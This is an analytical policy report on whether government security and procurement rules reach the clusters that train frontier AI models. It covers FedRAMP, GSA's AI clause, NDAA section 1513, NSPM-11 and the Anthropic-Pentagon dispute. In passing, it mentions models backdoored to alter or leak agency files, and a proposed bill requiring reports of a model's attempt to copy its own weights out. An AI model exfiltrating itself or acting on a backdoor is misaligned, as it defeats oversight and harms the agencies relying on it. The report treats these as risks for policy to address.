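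One can reasonably argue that security requirements for buying an AI service should cover the systems that trained it, because anyone who tampers with the training run can change the model, and the model processes everything the agency sends it. A backdoor could make an AI agent with access to an agency's files alter them or send them to an outsider. The argument is strongest when new weights pass automatically from the training cluster into the service, because an intruder in the cluster could then change the service directly.

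The argument against inclusion depends on the word "likely". A developer could argue that it tests every model before release, and that an attack through the training run is possible but unlikely. The rule's stated purpose also supports a narrow reading, since FedRAMP wants to avoid unnecessary review of components that don't affect the service's security. The provider draws the boundary under the rules, so the cluster stays out unless an assessor or FedRAMP objects.

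The narrow reading will probably prevail in most cases. It would cover the copy of the weights on the serving machines and the process that installs it there, but not the cluster that produced the weights.

Under either reading, the risk of theft alone cannot bring a training cluster into scope, because a thief who copies the weights harms the developer, and perhaps the public, but leaves the agency's data untouched. If the risk of tampering did bring the cluster into scope, the developer would have to control access to it, which would also make theft harder.

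The reporting rules have the same gap. Providers must report an incident to FedRAMP if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Earlier rules also covered potential losses, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. Under the current rules, a developer that lost its weights from a separate training cluster would normally not have to report the loss.

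Coverage is weaker still when a cloud company sells access to another developer's model, because the training cluster then belongs to a third party. Even on the broad reading, the scope rule requires the cloud company only to document how and why it uses the third party's systems and what it does to reduce the risk to agency data. A developer can volunteer information about its training cluster in a supplement to its FedRAMP documents, but FedRAMP does not certify anything described there.

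### A model fine-tuned on agency data

An agency might upload several thousand past benefit decisions to fine-tune a model to draft new ones. Those decisions are federal customer data, and the machines that train on them handle that data. If the certified service includes fine-tuning, the scope rule covers those machines, their storage and the accounts that control them.

It is less clear whether the resulting weights count as federal customer data. Federal customer data is material that the agency supplies, whereas the provider's system produces the weights. However, a fine-tuned model can memorise and repeat passages from its training examples, so a copy of the weights may contain agency data. During the job, the weights sit on machines that are already in scope. If the provider later moved a checkpoint to other storage, it would have to decide whether that storage now handled federal customer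 data. The definition does not settle this, but the cautious answer is yes.

The coverage does not extend back to the base model. The cluster that first trained it, perhaps months earlier, never held the benefit decisions.

An agency can also rent machines from a certified cloud provider and fine-tune an open model itself. FedRAMP then covers only the provider's share of the security work, and the agency has to approve the resulting system under its own procedures.

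### A cluster that both trains and serves

If one cluster both trains models and answers agency prompts, FedRAMP covers at least part of it. The machines that answer prompts handle federal customer data, and the scheduler, shared storage and administrators' accounts are likely to affect that data, because anyone who controls them could read it or take the service offline. A machine that switches between serving agencies and training models stays in scope while it trains.

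The provider can shrink this scope by dividing the cluster. If the training machines have their own network, storage and administrators, the provider can argue that only the serving machines are in scope. Separating them would probably protect agency data better, since a careless researcher could no longer expose it. It would also free the training machines from FedRAMP's requirements, so a developer that finds those requirements burdensome has two reasons to do it.

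### The AI fast track and OpenAI's authorisation

In August FedRAMP (2025) began prioritizing conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service needed business features such as single sign-on and role-based access, and a place on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of contracts from which agencies can order. It also needed either demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. The provider had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

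Only one criterion mentioned training. If a provider trained a model on a customer's data, information from that training could not leave the customer's environment without the customer's permission. This protected an agency that fine-tuned a model but placed no condition on how the developer trained the original model.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had received FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets agencies build OpenAI's models into their own software. Agencies could use OpenAI's most powerful models at the time, including GPT-5.5. The authorisation dates from the pilot period, and since October FedRAMP has distinguished pilot certifications from full ones on its public marketplace.

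According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, agencies must send API requests to a separate government address. The page lists seven supported API methods, none for fine-tuning. OpenAI promises not to train models on customer data and adds access restrictions to the government versions.

OpenAI's authorised service appears to be a chatbot whose model was trained separately. OpenAI publicly describes the authorisation in terms of products and features, and does not claim that it covers the clusters that trained the models. OpenAI does not train on customer data, so those clusters should not handle federal customer data and could be in scope only if they are likely to affect it. The government service has a separate web address but may still share hardware with other services, so some shared systems may also be in scope. The authorisation alone is therefore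 not evidence that the cluster that trained GPT-5.5 met the Moderate requirements. OpenAI gives agencies the exact boundary through its Trust Portal, where they can check whether the training cluster is included.

### GSA's clause on language models

GSA has also written a contract clause specifically for AI, numbered 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation. It circulated a draft in January and formally requested comments on 17 June (Holland & Knight, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the final text as a deviation, which let contracting officers use it before the formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). GSA also scheduled it to be added to the Multiple Award Schedule in November.

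The law firm Wiley summarises the final text in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause applies only when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature, such as a chatbot, an AI agent or a document tool, and the model receives or produces government data. It does not apply if the contractor uses language models only on its internal systems. An earlier version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities".

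The flow-down terms cover a supplier that trained the model only if it also handles government data. Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data as part of the purchase. But the final text defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something for the contract and also processes, transmits or handles government data. Suppose an agency buys an assistant from a software company that uses another developer's model. If that developer runs the model and receives the agency's prompts, it is a subcontractor and must accept the clause. If it licenses the weights to the software company, which runs them on its own machines, the developer never handles government data and falls outside the definition, even though it did all the training.

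GSA's June draft defined four supply-chain roles, including "Developer", and required contractors to pass relevant duties to subcontractors in those roles, according to PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracting. The final text drops the role definitions. The June wording might have made it easier to argue that a developer that only trained the model had its own duties, but those duties would still have concerned government data.

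The contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. An intruder who exposed an agency's prompts could cause such a violation, but one who stole the developer's weights from a separate cluster would not, unless the intruder also reached government data or the developer had broken another term.

The clause could extend further than FedRAMP in one respect. It covers what the model produces as well as what the agency supplies. It also defines "Government Usage Context" as records of the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its non-public activities. FedRAMP's definition of federal customer data excludes usage records that the provider generates. A developer that copied such records to a research cluster, perhaps to study how people use its model, might therefore bring that cluster under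 some of the clause's duties. The developer could avoid this by keeping the records elsewhere.

### OMB's purchasing memo

OMB's April 2025 memo, M-25-22, instructs agencies on how to buy AI. The GSA clause goes into individual contracts and binds suppliers directly, whereas the memo binds them only through the terms that agencies write. The memo is broader, covering AI in general and subjects such as competition, privacy, dependence on one vendor and a preference for American products.

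The memo's main rule on training requires contracts to prohibit suppliers from using non-public agency data, or the results a system produces from it, to train commercial or public models without the agency's explicit consent. GSA's June draft also barred the use of government data for training. These rules keep agencies' information out of products sold to others. They also keep government data out of the developer's main training cluster, which removes the most direct reason for FedRAMP or the GSA clause to cover that cluster.

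Neither the memo nor the clause sets a security standard for a developer's own weights or for the cluster that trains them. A model fine-tuned for an agency has better protection, because its weights may contain government data and because the June draft gave the government ownership of custom developments, which could include such a model.

An agency can still use its contract to require a provider to protect additional data, as FedRAMP acknowledges in its definitions. The contract could name the training cluster, require the developer to apply a particular baseline there, and extend incident reporting to stolen weights. The agency would have to negotiate those terms itself and find a way to check compliance, because FedRAMP's assessor would have no reason to look at the cluster.

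### British, French and German schemes

The main European schemes also assess a service, and they differ more in who checks it than in how much of its training they cover.

The United Kingdom has no direct equivalent of FedRAMP certification. Instead, its National Cyber Security Centre publishes 14 cloud security principles, suppliers explain how they meet them, and each public body judges whether the explanation is good enough. The principles include secure development and supply-chain security, so a buyer could reasonably ask how the supplier protected the training run, but is not obliged to. A separate, voluntary British code of practice on AI security, published in January 2025, directly addresses how developers protect models, training data and development environments.

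France's SecNumCloud is stricter. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, qualifies individual cloud services after an outside audit, and limits on foreign ownership are meant to keep customers' data beyond the reach of non-European law. But the qualification applies only to the named service. A French company could run an American open-weight model on a qualified service, and that would not be evidence that the American cluster that trained the model was secure.

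Germany's C5 is a catalogue of criteria from the Federal Office for Information Security. An auditor reports on whether a provider meets them. As with SOC 2, the provider describes the system under review and can leave out a separate training cluster. Both C5 and SecNumCloud require secure software development. An auditor might apply those requirements to training, but they were written for ordinary software. In 2021 the German office published a companion catalogue for AI cloud services, AIC4, with criteria on training data and on a model's resistance to attack. AIC4 covers more of the training process than C5 does, but it mainly addresses whether the finished service is reliable and secure.

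## US defence and intelligence rules for securing purchased AI

Civilian purchasing rules apply mainly to systems that handle government data, so they rarely extend to the cluster that trained a commercial model. The main US defence provision, section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, covers the AI system itself. The Act, which sets Pentagon policy each year, became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it. Contractors have no new duties under the section until the Pentagon has done so.

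### What section 1513 covers

The law's reach depends on two definitions. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces both. A "covered" technology is an AI system that the Pentagon has acquired, plus "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle of such system". The definition gives five examples of components:

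- source code
- model weights and other numerical parameters
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system
- data used in its development
- software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy

All five listed components are information, not chips, networks or buildings. The list is not exhaustive, so the Pentagon could also treat a training cluster as a component, but a contractor could argue that hardware is unlike anything listed. Such a dispute may matter little in practice, because protecting weights requires securing the machines that hold them.

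A covered entity is an organisation that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon must require these organisations to follow the framework, either by amending its supplement to the federal purchasing rules (DFARS) or by taking "other similar action".

The framework has to address theft, tampering, poisoned data and counterfeit parts, among other risks. Protection must be proportionate to the danger that theft or alteration of the technology would pose to national security or foreign policy. FedRAMP has no equivalent, since it does not cover a theft of weights that leaves agency data untouched. However, section 1513 explicitly mentions insider risk only from the Pentagon's own workforce. A developer's employees, who may find it much easier to copy the weights, are covered only by a general instruction to address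 all relevant aspects of security.

As far as feasible, the Pentagon must draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend its existing schemes, including CMMC. Adding AI controls to CMMC would not be enough, because CMMC protects government information. The Pentagon would also have to make the presence of covered technology a separate trigger for CMMC's requirements. CMMC's suspension in 2026 makes it a less certain basis for the new rules.

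The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems. Its strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the legal term for government systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and classified information. No civilian purchasing rule requires anything close to this, but the standard is loose because protection varies widely among national security systems. Under another clause, the Pentagon must design the extra requirements to cover all its software where feasible, and AI-specific parts are optional. The framework could therefore easily omit measures such as the SL5 draft's hardware limit on outbound data.

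### Four hard cases

The Pentagon often buys commercial models whose training finished before it signed a contract. If a developer trains a model in spring and sells the Pentagon access to it in June, the model's weights, code and training data are still components of the acquired system, and the developer becomes a covered entity by hosting the model under the contract. The Pentagon could then require the developer to protect the weights and any old checkpoints it still holds, but no rule could undo a theft or the insertion of a backdoor that happened in the spring.

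The law doesn't cover model B until the Pentagon acquires it. But if the developer trains model B with the same code and methods, the cluster training it contains covered components. The developer could object that under the contract it only hosts model A, and that it did its development work earlier, for itself. It could also point out that section 1513 calls for requirements "narrowly tailored" to the specific technologies a company handles. The text supports either reading, so the Pentagon's rule would have to settle the question.

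A cloud company might store a developer's encrypted checkpoints without holding the key. If it stores them under its own Pentagon contract, it is still a covered entity under section 1513, because the definition has no exception for encrypted weights. The rules must take account of the different tasks that companies perform, so a storage company could face lighter secrecy requirements than one that runs the model, although it would still have to prevent anyone from deleting or replacing the files. If the cloud company stores the checkpoints for the developer under a private contract, section 1513 does not bind it directly, even if it has other Pentagon contracts, because the storage itself must take place under a Pentagon agreement.

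The developer of an open-weight model may have no contract with the Pentagon, because a Pentagon team can download the weights for free and run them on its own machines. It is doubtful that the Pentagon has "acquired" a model obtained this way, since federal purchasing rules generally use the word for things the government obtains by contract with public money. A contractor that fine-tunes or hosts the model for the Pentagon would be covered. It would have good reason to protect the fine-tuned weights and to check that nobody had altered the download, but no reason to guard the original weights against theft.

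Any poisoned data in an open-weight model would have entered during training, on a cluster that no Pentagon contract covers. US defence law addresses that risk by restricting which models agencies use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using models from DeepSeek and, more generally, from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, though waivers are possible case by case. Section 6603 directs intelligence agencies to write testing policies that extend to publicly available models in classified environments.

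The largest gap in Section 1513 involves resellers. A software company might hold the Pentagon contract and only pass on accounts for a developer's chatbot. The reseller does not develop, deploy, store or host the model, while the developer does all of those things but has no contract with the Pentagon. Read literally, the law covers neither company. The developer's licence terms might count as an "other agreement" with the Pentagon, but they would be a weak basis for expensive duties. The Pentagon could solve the problem by requiring resellers to pass the security requirements on to the developer and its cloud host. Section 1513 does not mention such a requirement, but its instruction to address supply-chain risks gives the Pentagon grounds to include one.

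### The cost of slowing development

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the security it would gain against delays to AI development and deployment. It must also compare competing requirements openly, to get the most protection for the least burden. For example, requiring two-person approval to copy weights would interrupt few people and could stop an insider acting alone, while a ban on writing code interactively near the weights would slow researchers all day. An official could reasonably require two-person approval at many contractors but ban interactive coding at very few.

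The Pentagon must consider the effects on national security and US technological leadership as well as on itself, so it can count harm to the public that a developer would leave out of its own budget. In practice, it is still hard to weigh that harm against delay, because officials can measure delay in weeks and dollars but nobody knows the yearly chance that a foreign state will steal a particular model.

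Opinions differ on how the Pentagon will balance speed against security. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declares that "speed wins" and accepts "imperfect alignment" as a lesser risk than moving too slowly. They take the memo as a sign that the Pentagon will probably put speed first. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree on cybersecurity, because Hegseth has also said that the military must employ AI securely. His statement is weaker evidence that training clusters will be secured, since the military can run a model on a well-protected network after a developer has trained it on a poorly protected commercial one.

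### What has happened since December 2025

The table lists the main documents and actions that section 1513, related provisions and a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, require.

| Requirement | Source | Due | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on AI cybersecurity | Section 1512 | 16 June 2026 | The Pentagon |
| Progress update to Congress | Section 1513 | 16 June 2026 | The Pentagon |
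| Report on the Pentagon's AI security | Section 1512 | 31 August 2026 | The Pentagon |
| Roadmap for computing, including high-security facilities | NSPM-11 | 3 September 2026 | National security agencies |
| Partnerships to protect AI developers | NSPM-11 | 3 October 2026 | Agencies and willing companies |
| Baseline AI security practices | NSPM-11 | 3 October 2026 | National security agencies |
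| Methods for testing and conformity checks | NSPM-11 | 3 October 2026 | National security agencies |
| Framework for assessing AI models | Section 1533 | 1 June 2027 | The Pentagon |
| Security framework and contract rules | Section 1513 | No date | Contractors |

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the only item that would impose security duties on contractors, and leaves the Pentagon to set its own timetable as part of the framework. The update was due in mid-June. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* appeared after that date, in July, and Basumallik and colleagues, writing the same month, still treated the framework as a future document. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the framework since. The update goes to congressional committees, and section 1513 does not require anyone to publish it.

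Section 1512 concerns the Pentagon's own security. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must cover the whole life of an AI system and threats such as tampering, data leakage and serialisation attacks. In a serialisation attack, somebody hides code in a saved model file, and the code runs when a user loads the file. Training clusters constantly save and reload such files as checkpoints, so a good policy on these attacks would also be useful to developers. The August report had to identify gaps in the Pentagon's protection and any further legal powers it needs. Three weeks before the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still due. Like the June update, the report goes to Congress and may never become public.

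The assessment framework under section 1533 will include FedRAMP's security requirements, according to Basumallik and colleagues. If it relies on FedRAMP alone for security, it will cover training systems as narrowly as FedRAMP does. Pentagon officials have until January 2028 to assess the major AI systems already in use. The definition of a major system excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research or testing. Some of the most capable systems could fall into these groups.

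### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. It defines AI security as protection from design through deployment and across the whole "technology stack", including chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networks. Training infrastructure fits this definition more clearly than section 1513's list of components. But the memorandum directs agencies rather than developers, who have to comply only with what agencies write into contracts.

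The roadmap due in September was to set out how to give national security agencies enough computing power. It should include new AI facilities with high security requirements, if Congress funds them. These facilities would protect only training runs that agencies or developers carried out there, and would not change commercial developers' existing clusters.

The partnerships could help those clusters more. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage practice attacks with companies, help improve the security of data centres, and fund or join research that companies cannot do alone. They may also help vet staff, which would address the gap in private vetting that the SL5 standard acknowledges. But the partnerships are for "willing" companies, so a developer with weak security can decline.

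The memorandum singles out malicious distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation of a model on its answers. Securing the training cluster does little against this when the attacker can get those answers through the public service.

The October deadline for baseline practices and conformity testing was for agencies to submit drafts to White House officials, who review them before publication. Some testing methods may remain classified, so a lack of public documents would not prove that agencies had missed the deadline. The two projects could supply much of what section 1513 requires. If the Pentagon added the baseline practices to its contract rules, contractors would have to follow them, and inspectors could use the conformity tests to check compliance.

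NSPM-11 also instructs agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies, though waivers can last up to a year. The policies call for rigorous security, so a persistently careless developer could in principle lose its contract. A more likely target is a supplier that can disable or restrict a system the military depends on, a concern related to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Agencies had the same 120 days to write baseline practices and to speed up their purchasing of the newest models.

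Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service. This threat is closer to the top of RAND's scale than any threat covered by civilian purchasing rules, but developers do not have to follow the guidance.

### Two reporting bills and the next defence act

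Two Senate bills would require developers to tell the Pentagon about security failures. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced one of them, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), on 2 June. It would add a reporting clause to new and existing contracts for frontier models. Contractors would have 72 hours to report stolen weights, poisoned training data, altered checkpoints, a compromise of a model's supply chain, or a model's attempt to copy its own weights out. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour.

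The clause would cover incidents involving any model that the contractor "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided". As worded, it would require a developer to report the theft of an unreleased model that the Pentagon had never bought. Section 1513 covers only acquired systems and their components, and GSA's civilian clause would not normally cover such a theft.

In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a second bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to further conditions. These companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to model weights and training, and certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate. The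 time limits are the same as in the June bill.

The threshold would exempt small suppliers. It would probably cover the largest developers, since four of them received Pentagon contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each, but actual spending could be less than half of that and fall below the threshold. The bill also explicitly covers a developer's insiders, whom section 1513 does not mention. The bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so a company could comply even if it truthfully reported that hundreds of employees can copy its weights.

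Parts of these proposals could become law through the next defence act. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes the reporting requirement as legislation Banks worked on as part of that act. An amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) in June called for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems and for an assessment of a single, highly secure Pentagon project to develop artificial general intelligence.

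The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill on 8 December, combining its own June version with the bill the House passed in July. Both chambers still had to approve the text. It includes a trial of software that automatically monitors data security in AI systems (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The trial could produce useful tools, but it does not set a security standard for developers.

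An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, proposed a programme to report and fix AI incidents within the Pentagon. The programme would cover incidents that arise during development, but a theft from a commercial developer's own cluster might not count as an incident within the Pentagon. Sections 1512 and 1513 of the draft cover a plan to deploy AI models faster and an update of policy on autonomous systems, and are separate from the security provisions with the same numbers in the fiscal 2026 act.

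### A broad definition without a rule

Section 1513 lets the Pentagon set security requirements for training systems much more directly than FedRAMP or the GSA clause lets civilian agencies. It names weights, code and development data as things to protect, and it treats their theft as a danger in itself. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on classified networks. The copy of a model on such a network should be well protected, so a thief would prefer the copy on the developer's own cluster, where section 1513 allows the Pentagon to require stronger protection.

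Section 1513 binds only contractors, so it works best on developers that sell directly to the Pentagon and want to keep doing so. The May agreements left out Anthropic, so even a complete set of rules could miss one of the leading developers. A company could also sell to the Pentagon through a reseller, or give up military business rather than comply.

The lack of rules is the more immediate weakness. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, a law-firm alert, notes that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act and took years to come into effect. Developers would replace their models many times over a similar period. The Pentagon could move faster, because the phrase "other similar action" may allow a quicker route than a full DFARS amendment, and it can already negotiate security terms in individual contracts. GSA took about nine months to turn its first draft clause on language models into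 a term that contracting officers could use. A security framework for frontier training clusters is harder to write, but a first rule could cover only a few measures, such as two-person approval for copying weights and prompt reporting of theft.

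## How much leverage governments have over AI developers

A developer can turn down a government contract if it dislikes the security terms. A government can therefore use its buying power to secure training clusters only if it is a large customer, the developer cannot serve it from a separate secure copy of its model, and the contract is worth more than the cost of complying. All three conditions are doubtful for frontier developers. Governments also control things that developers may want more than sales, such as export licences and intelligence about attackers.

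### Federal sales compared with developers' revenue

The US government is a huge buyer overall, and the General Services Administration alone oversees more than $126 billion in products and services bought through federal contracts. But the government's known purchases from frontier AI developers are small compared with those companies' revenue. Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, or an average of at most $100 million a year, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

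Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales up a recent short period to a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. By 31 October 2026 it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The Pentagon agreement was therefore worth at most 1.1 per cent of run-rate revenue at the end of 2025 and 0.12 per cent in October 2026.

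Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first. Under OneGov, a General Services Administration (GSA) programme that negotiates one price for the whole government, GSA offered Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA, 2025). OpenAI charged each agency $1 a year for ChatGPT (GovExec, *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*, 2025). GSA then obtained Google's Gemini for 47 cents per agency and xAI's Grok for 42 cents.

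Developers probably accepted these prices to get federal workers used to their products before charging more. OpenAI's new agreement took effect on 1 October 2026 and runs for 27 months. Agencies pay for what they use at a 50 per cent discount, with no minimum order. The agreement therefore guarantees OpenAI no income that an agency could threaten to withdraw.

GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The savings give a rough idea of what that access would have cost at normal prices, although agencies would surely have bought less of it. Even if one developer earned the whole $1.4 billion in one year, that would be less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's October run rate. The savings also show that GSA has used its bargaining power mostly to press for lower prices rather than stricter terms.

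Governments have much more buying power over small developers than large ones. A $100 million contract would supply half the revenue of a company that takes in $200 million, and such a company might rebuild its training systems to keep it. But small developers' models are usually less valuable to a foreign state, so governments have less leverage over the developers whose weights most need protecting.

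### Serving the government from a separate copy

Anthropic already supplies national security agencies separately from its other customers. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ends once it has provided the model. The company cannot change a deployed copy, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts.

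In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon approved Claude for FedRAMP High workloads and for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest cloud security levels for unclassified information. These approvals cover the cloud service but not the training cluster.

One condition went beyond a single product. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. This kind of vetting examines the company, including who owns and runs it, but does not bring the company's commercial research clusters up to the standard for classified systems.

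An agency with a separate copy of a Claude model still depends on the training cluster for new models, because Anthropic cannot update a model as it would ordinary software and has to train a replacement. An agency that wants each new model could therefore name the training cluster in the contract and ask for evidence about the run that produced the model.

### Whether the contract covers the cost

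The contract, worth up to $100 million a year, easily covers the cost of ordinary certification. The highest estimate a provider gave GAO for FedRAMP was $3.7 million.

But a security measure that slows training even slightly can cancel the value of the Pentagon agreement, because frontier developers spend so much on computing. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year. If a security rule wasted one thousandth of that capacity, the loss would be about $108 million a year, more than the agreement could pay. The commitments also include machines that serve customers, so a rule for training clusters alone would waste less.

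The government can therefore expect developers to accept cheap measures, especially ones they already planned to adopt, such as two-person approval for copying weights, but it cannot expect contracts of this size to cover the cost of SL5's isolated networks and restrictions on writing code.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The best-documented case of a frontier developer rejecting government terms was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, not the security of training clusters. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

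On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

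The Pentagon mainly argues that the military cannot rely on a supplier that might withdraw its product over a policy disagreement (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Thayer adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Anthropic responds that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law predates what AI can do. It also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

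Two courts have reached different results under different laws:

- **California.** On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements and had denied it a fair process. It also said that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI supplier.
- **Washington, D.C.** On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a separate exclusion under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, by two votes to one. The majority found that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

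On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the exclusion from Pentagon systems stands, and many other agencies still use Claude (Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026)).

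#### What the dispute shows about bargaining

The Pentagon agreement alone was too small to make Anthropic give up a term it cared about. But Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's yearly value. The company had a reason to estimate high, but more than 100 business customers did contact it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration.

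A frontier developer can lose the Pentagon as a customer and keep growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue run rate still rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion ten months later. This does not prove that the measures were harmless, because revenue might have grown faster without them, and on 26 March the California court suspended the ones it was reviewing. The company evidently still considers such conflicts a serious risk. In its prospectus, it warns investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

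Competition strengthened the Pentagon's position. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic had, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The Pentagon's ability to impose a security term would also depend on how other developers responded. If most accept the term, the Pentagon can do without one that refuses, but if they all refuse, it has to drop the term or go without frontier models.

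The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic. It banned contractors from using Claude but required the company to keep supplying the model for up to six months, and the government was soon exploring how to adopt Anthropic's newer Mythos model. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, describes the government as one of the largest customers for a technology it cannot replicate, and Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing access to a leading company's talent and technology.

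Security terms would probably meet less resistance than the terms Anthropic rejected. The company had already accepted long vetting and FedRAMP High, but it regarded the two usage limits as essential to its purpose. A developer's objection to a security rule is more likely to be about cost or delay, which the two sides can negotiate.

If the appeals ruling stands, the government could also use the 2018 law to press AI developers to improve security. The law covers the risk that somebody will sabotage or manipulate a product, including during its design and production. A training run that intruders could poison fits that description well. But an exclusion order only removes a supplier, without specifying what protection would be enough for other developers.

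### Chips, land, intelligence and early testing

Governments can attach security conditions to other things that developers need. Some of these conditions affect a training cluster more directly than conditions on the purchase of a finished model do.

| What the government offers | Reach over training clusters | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for AI chips | The overseas site that receives them | US clusters do not need one |
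| Federal land and power | The site itself | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Threat intelligence and staff vetting | The developer's defences and employees | Withholding help can leave a weak developer weaker |
| Early testing of new models | None | Developers take part voluntarily |

#### Export licences

In October 2024 the Commerce Department opened its validated end-user programme to data centres. An overseas operator that passes a review can receive advanced American chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The review covers physical and computer security, partly to stop anyone diverting the chips to a prohibited buyer.

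The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models and set security terms for approved data centres, based partly on FedRAMP High. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

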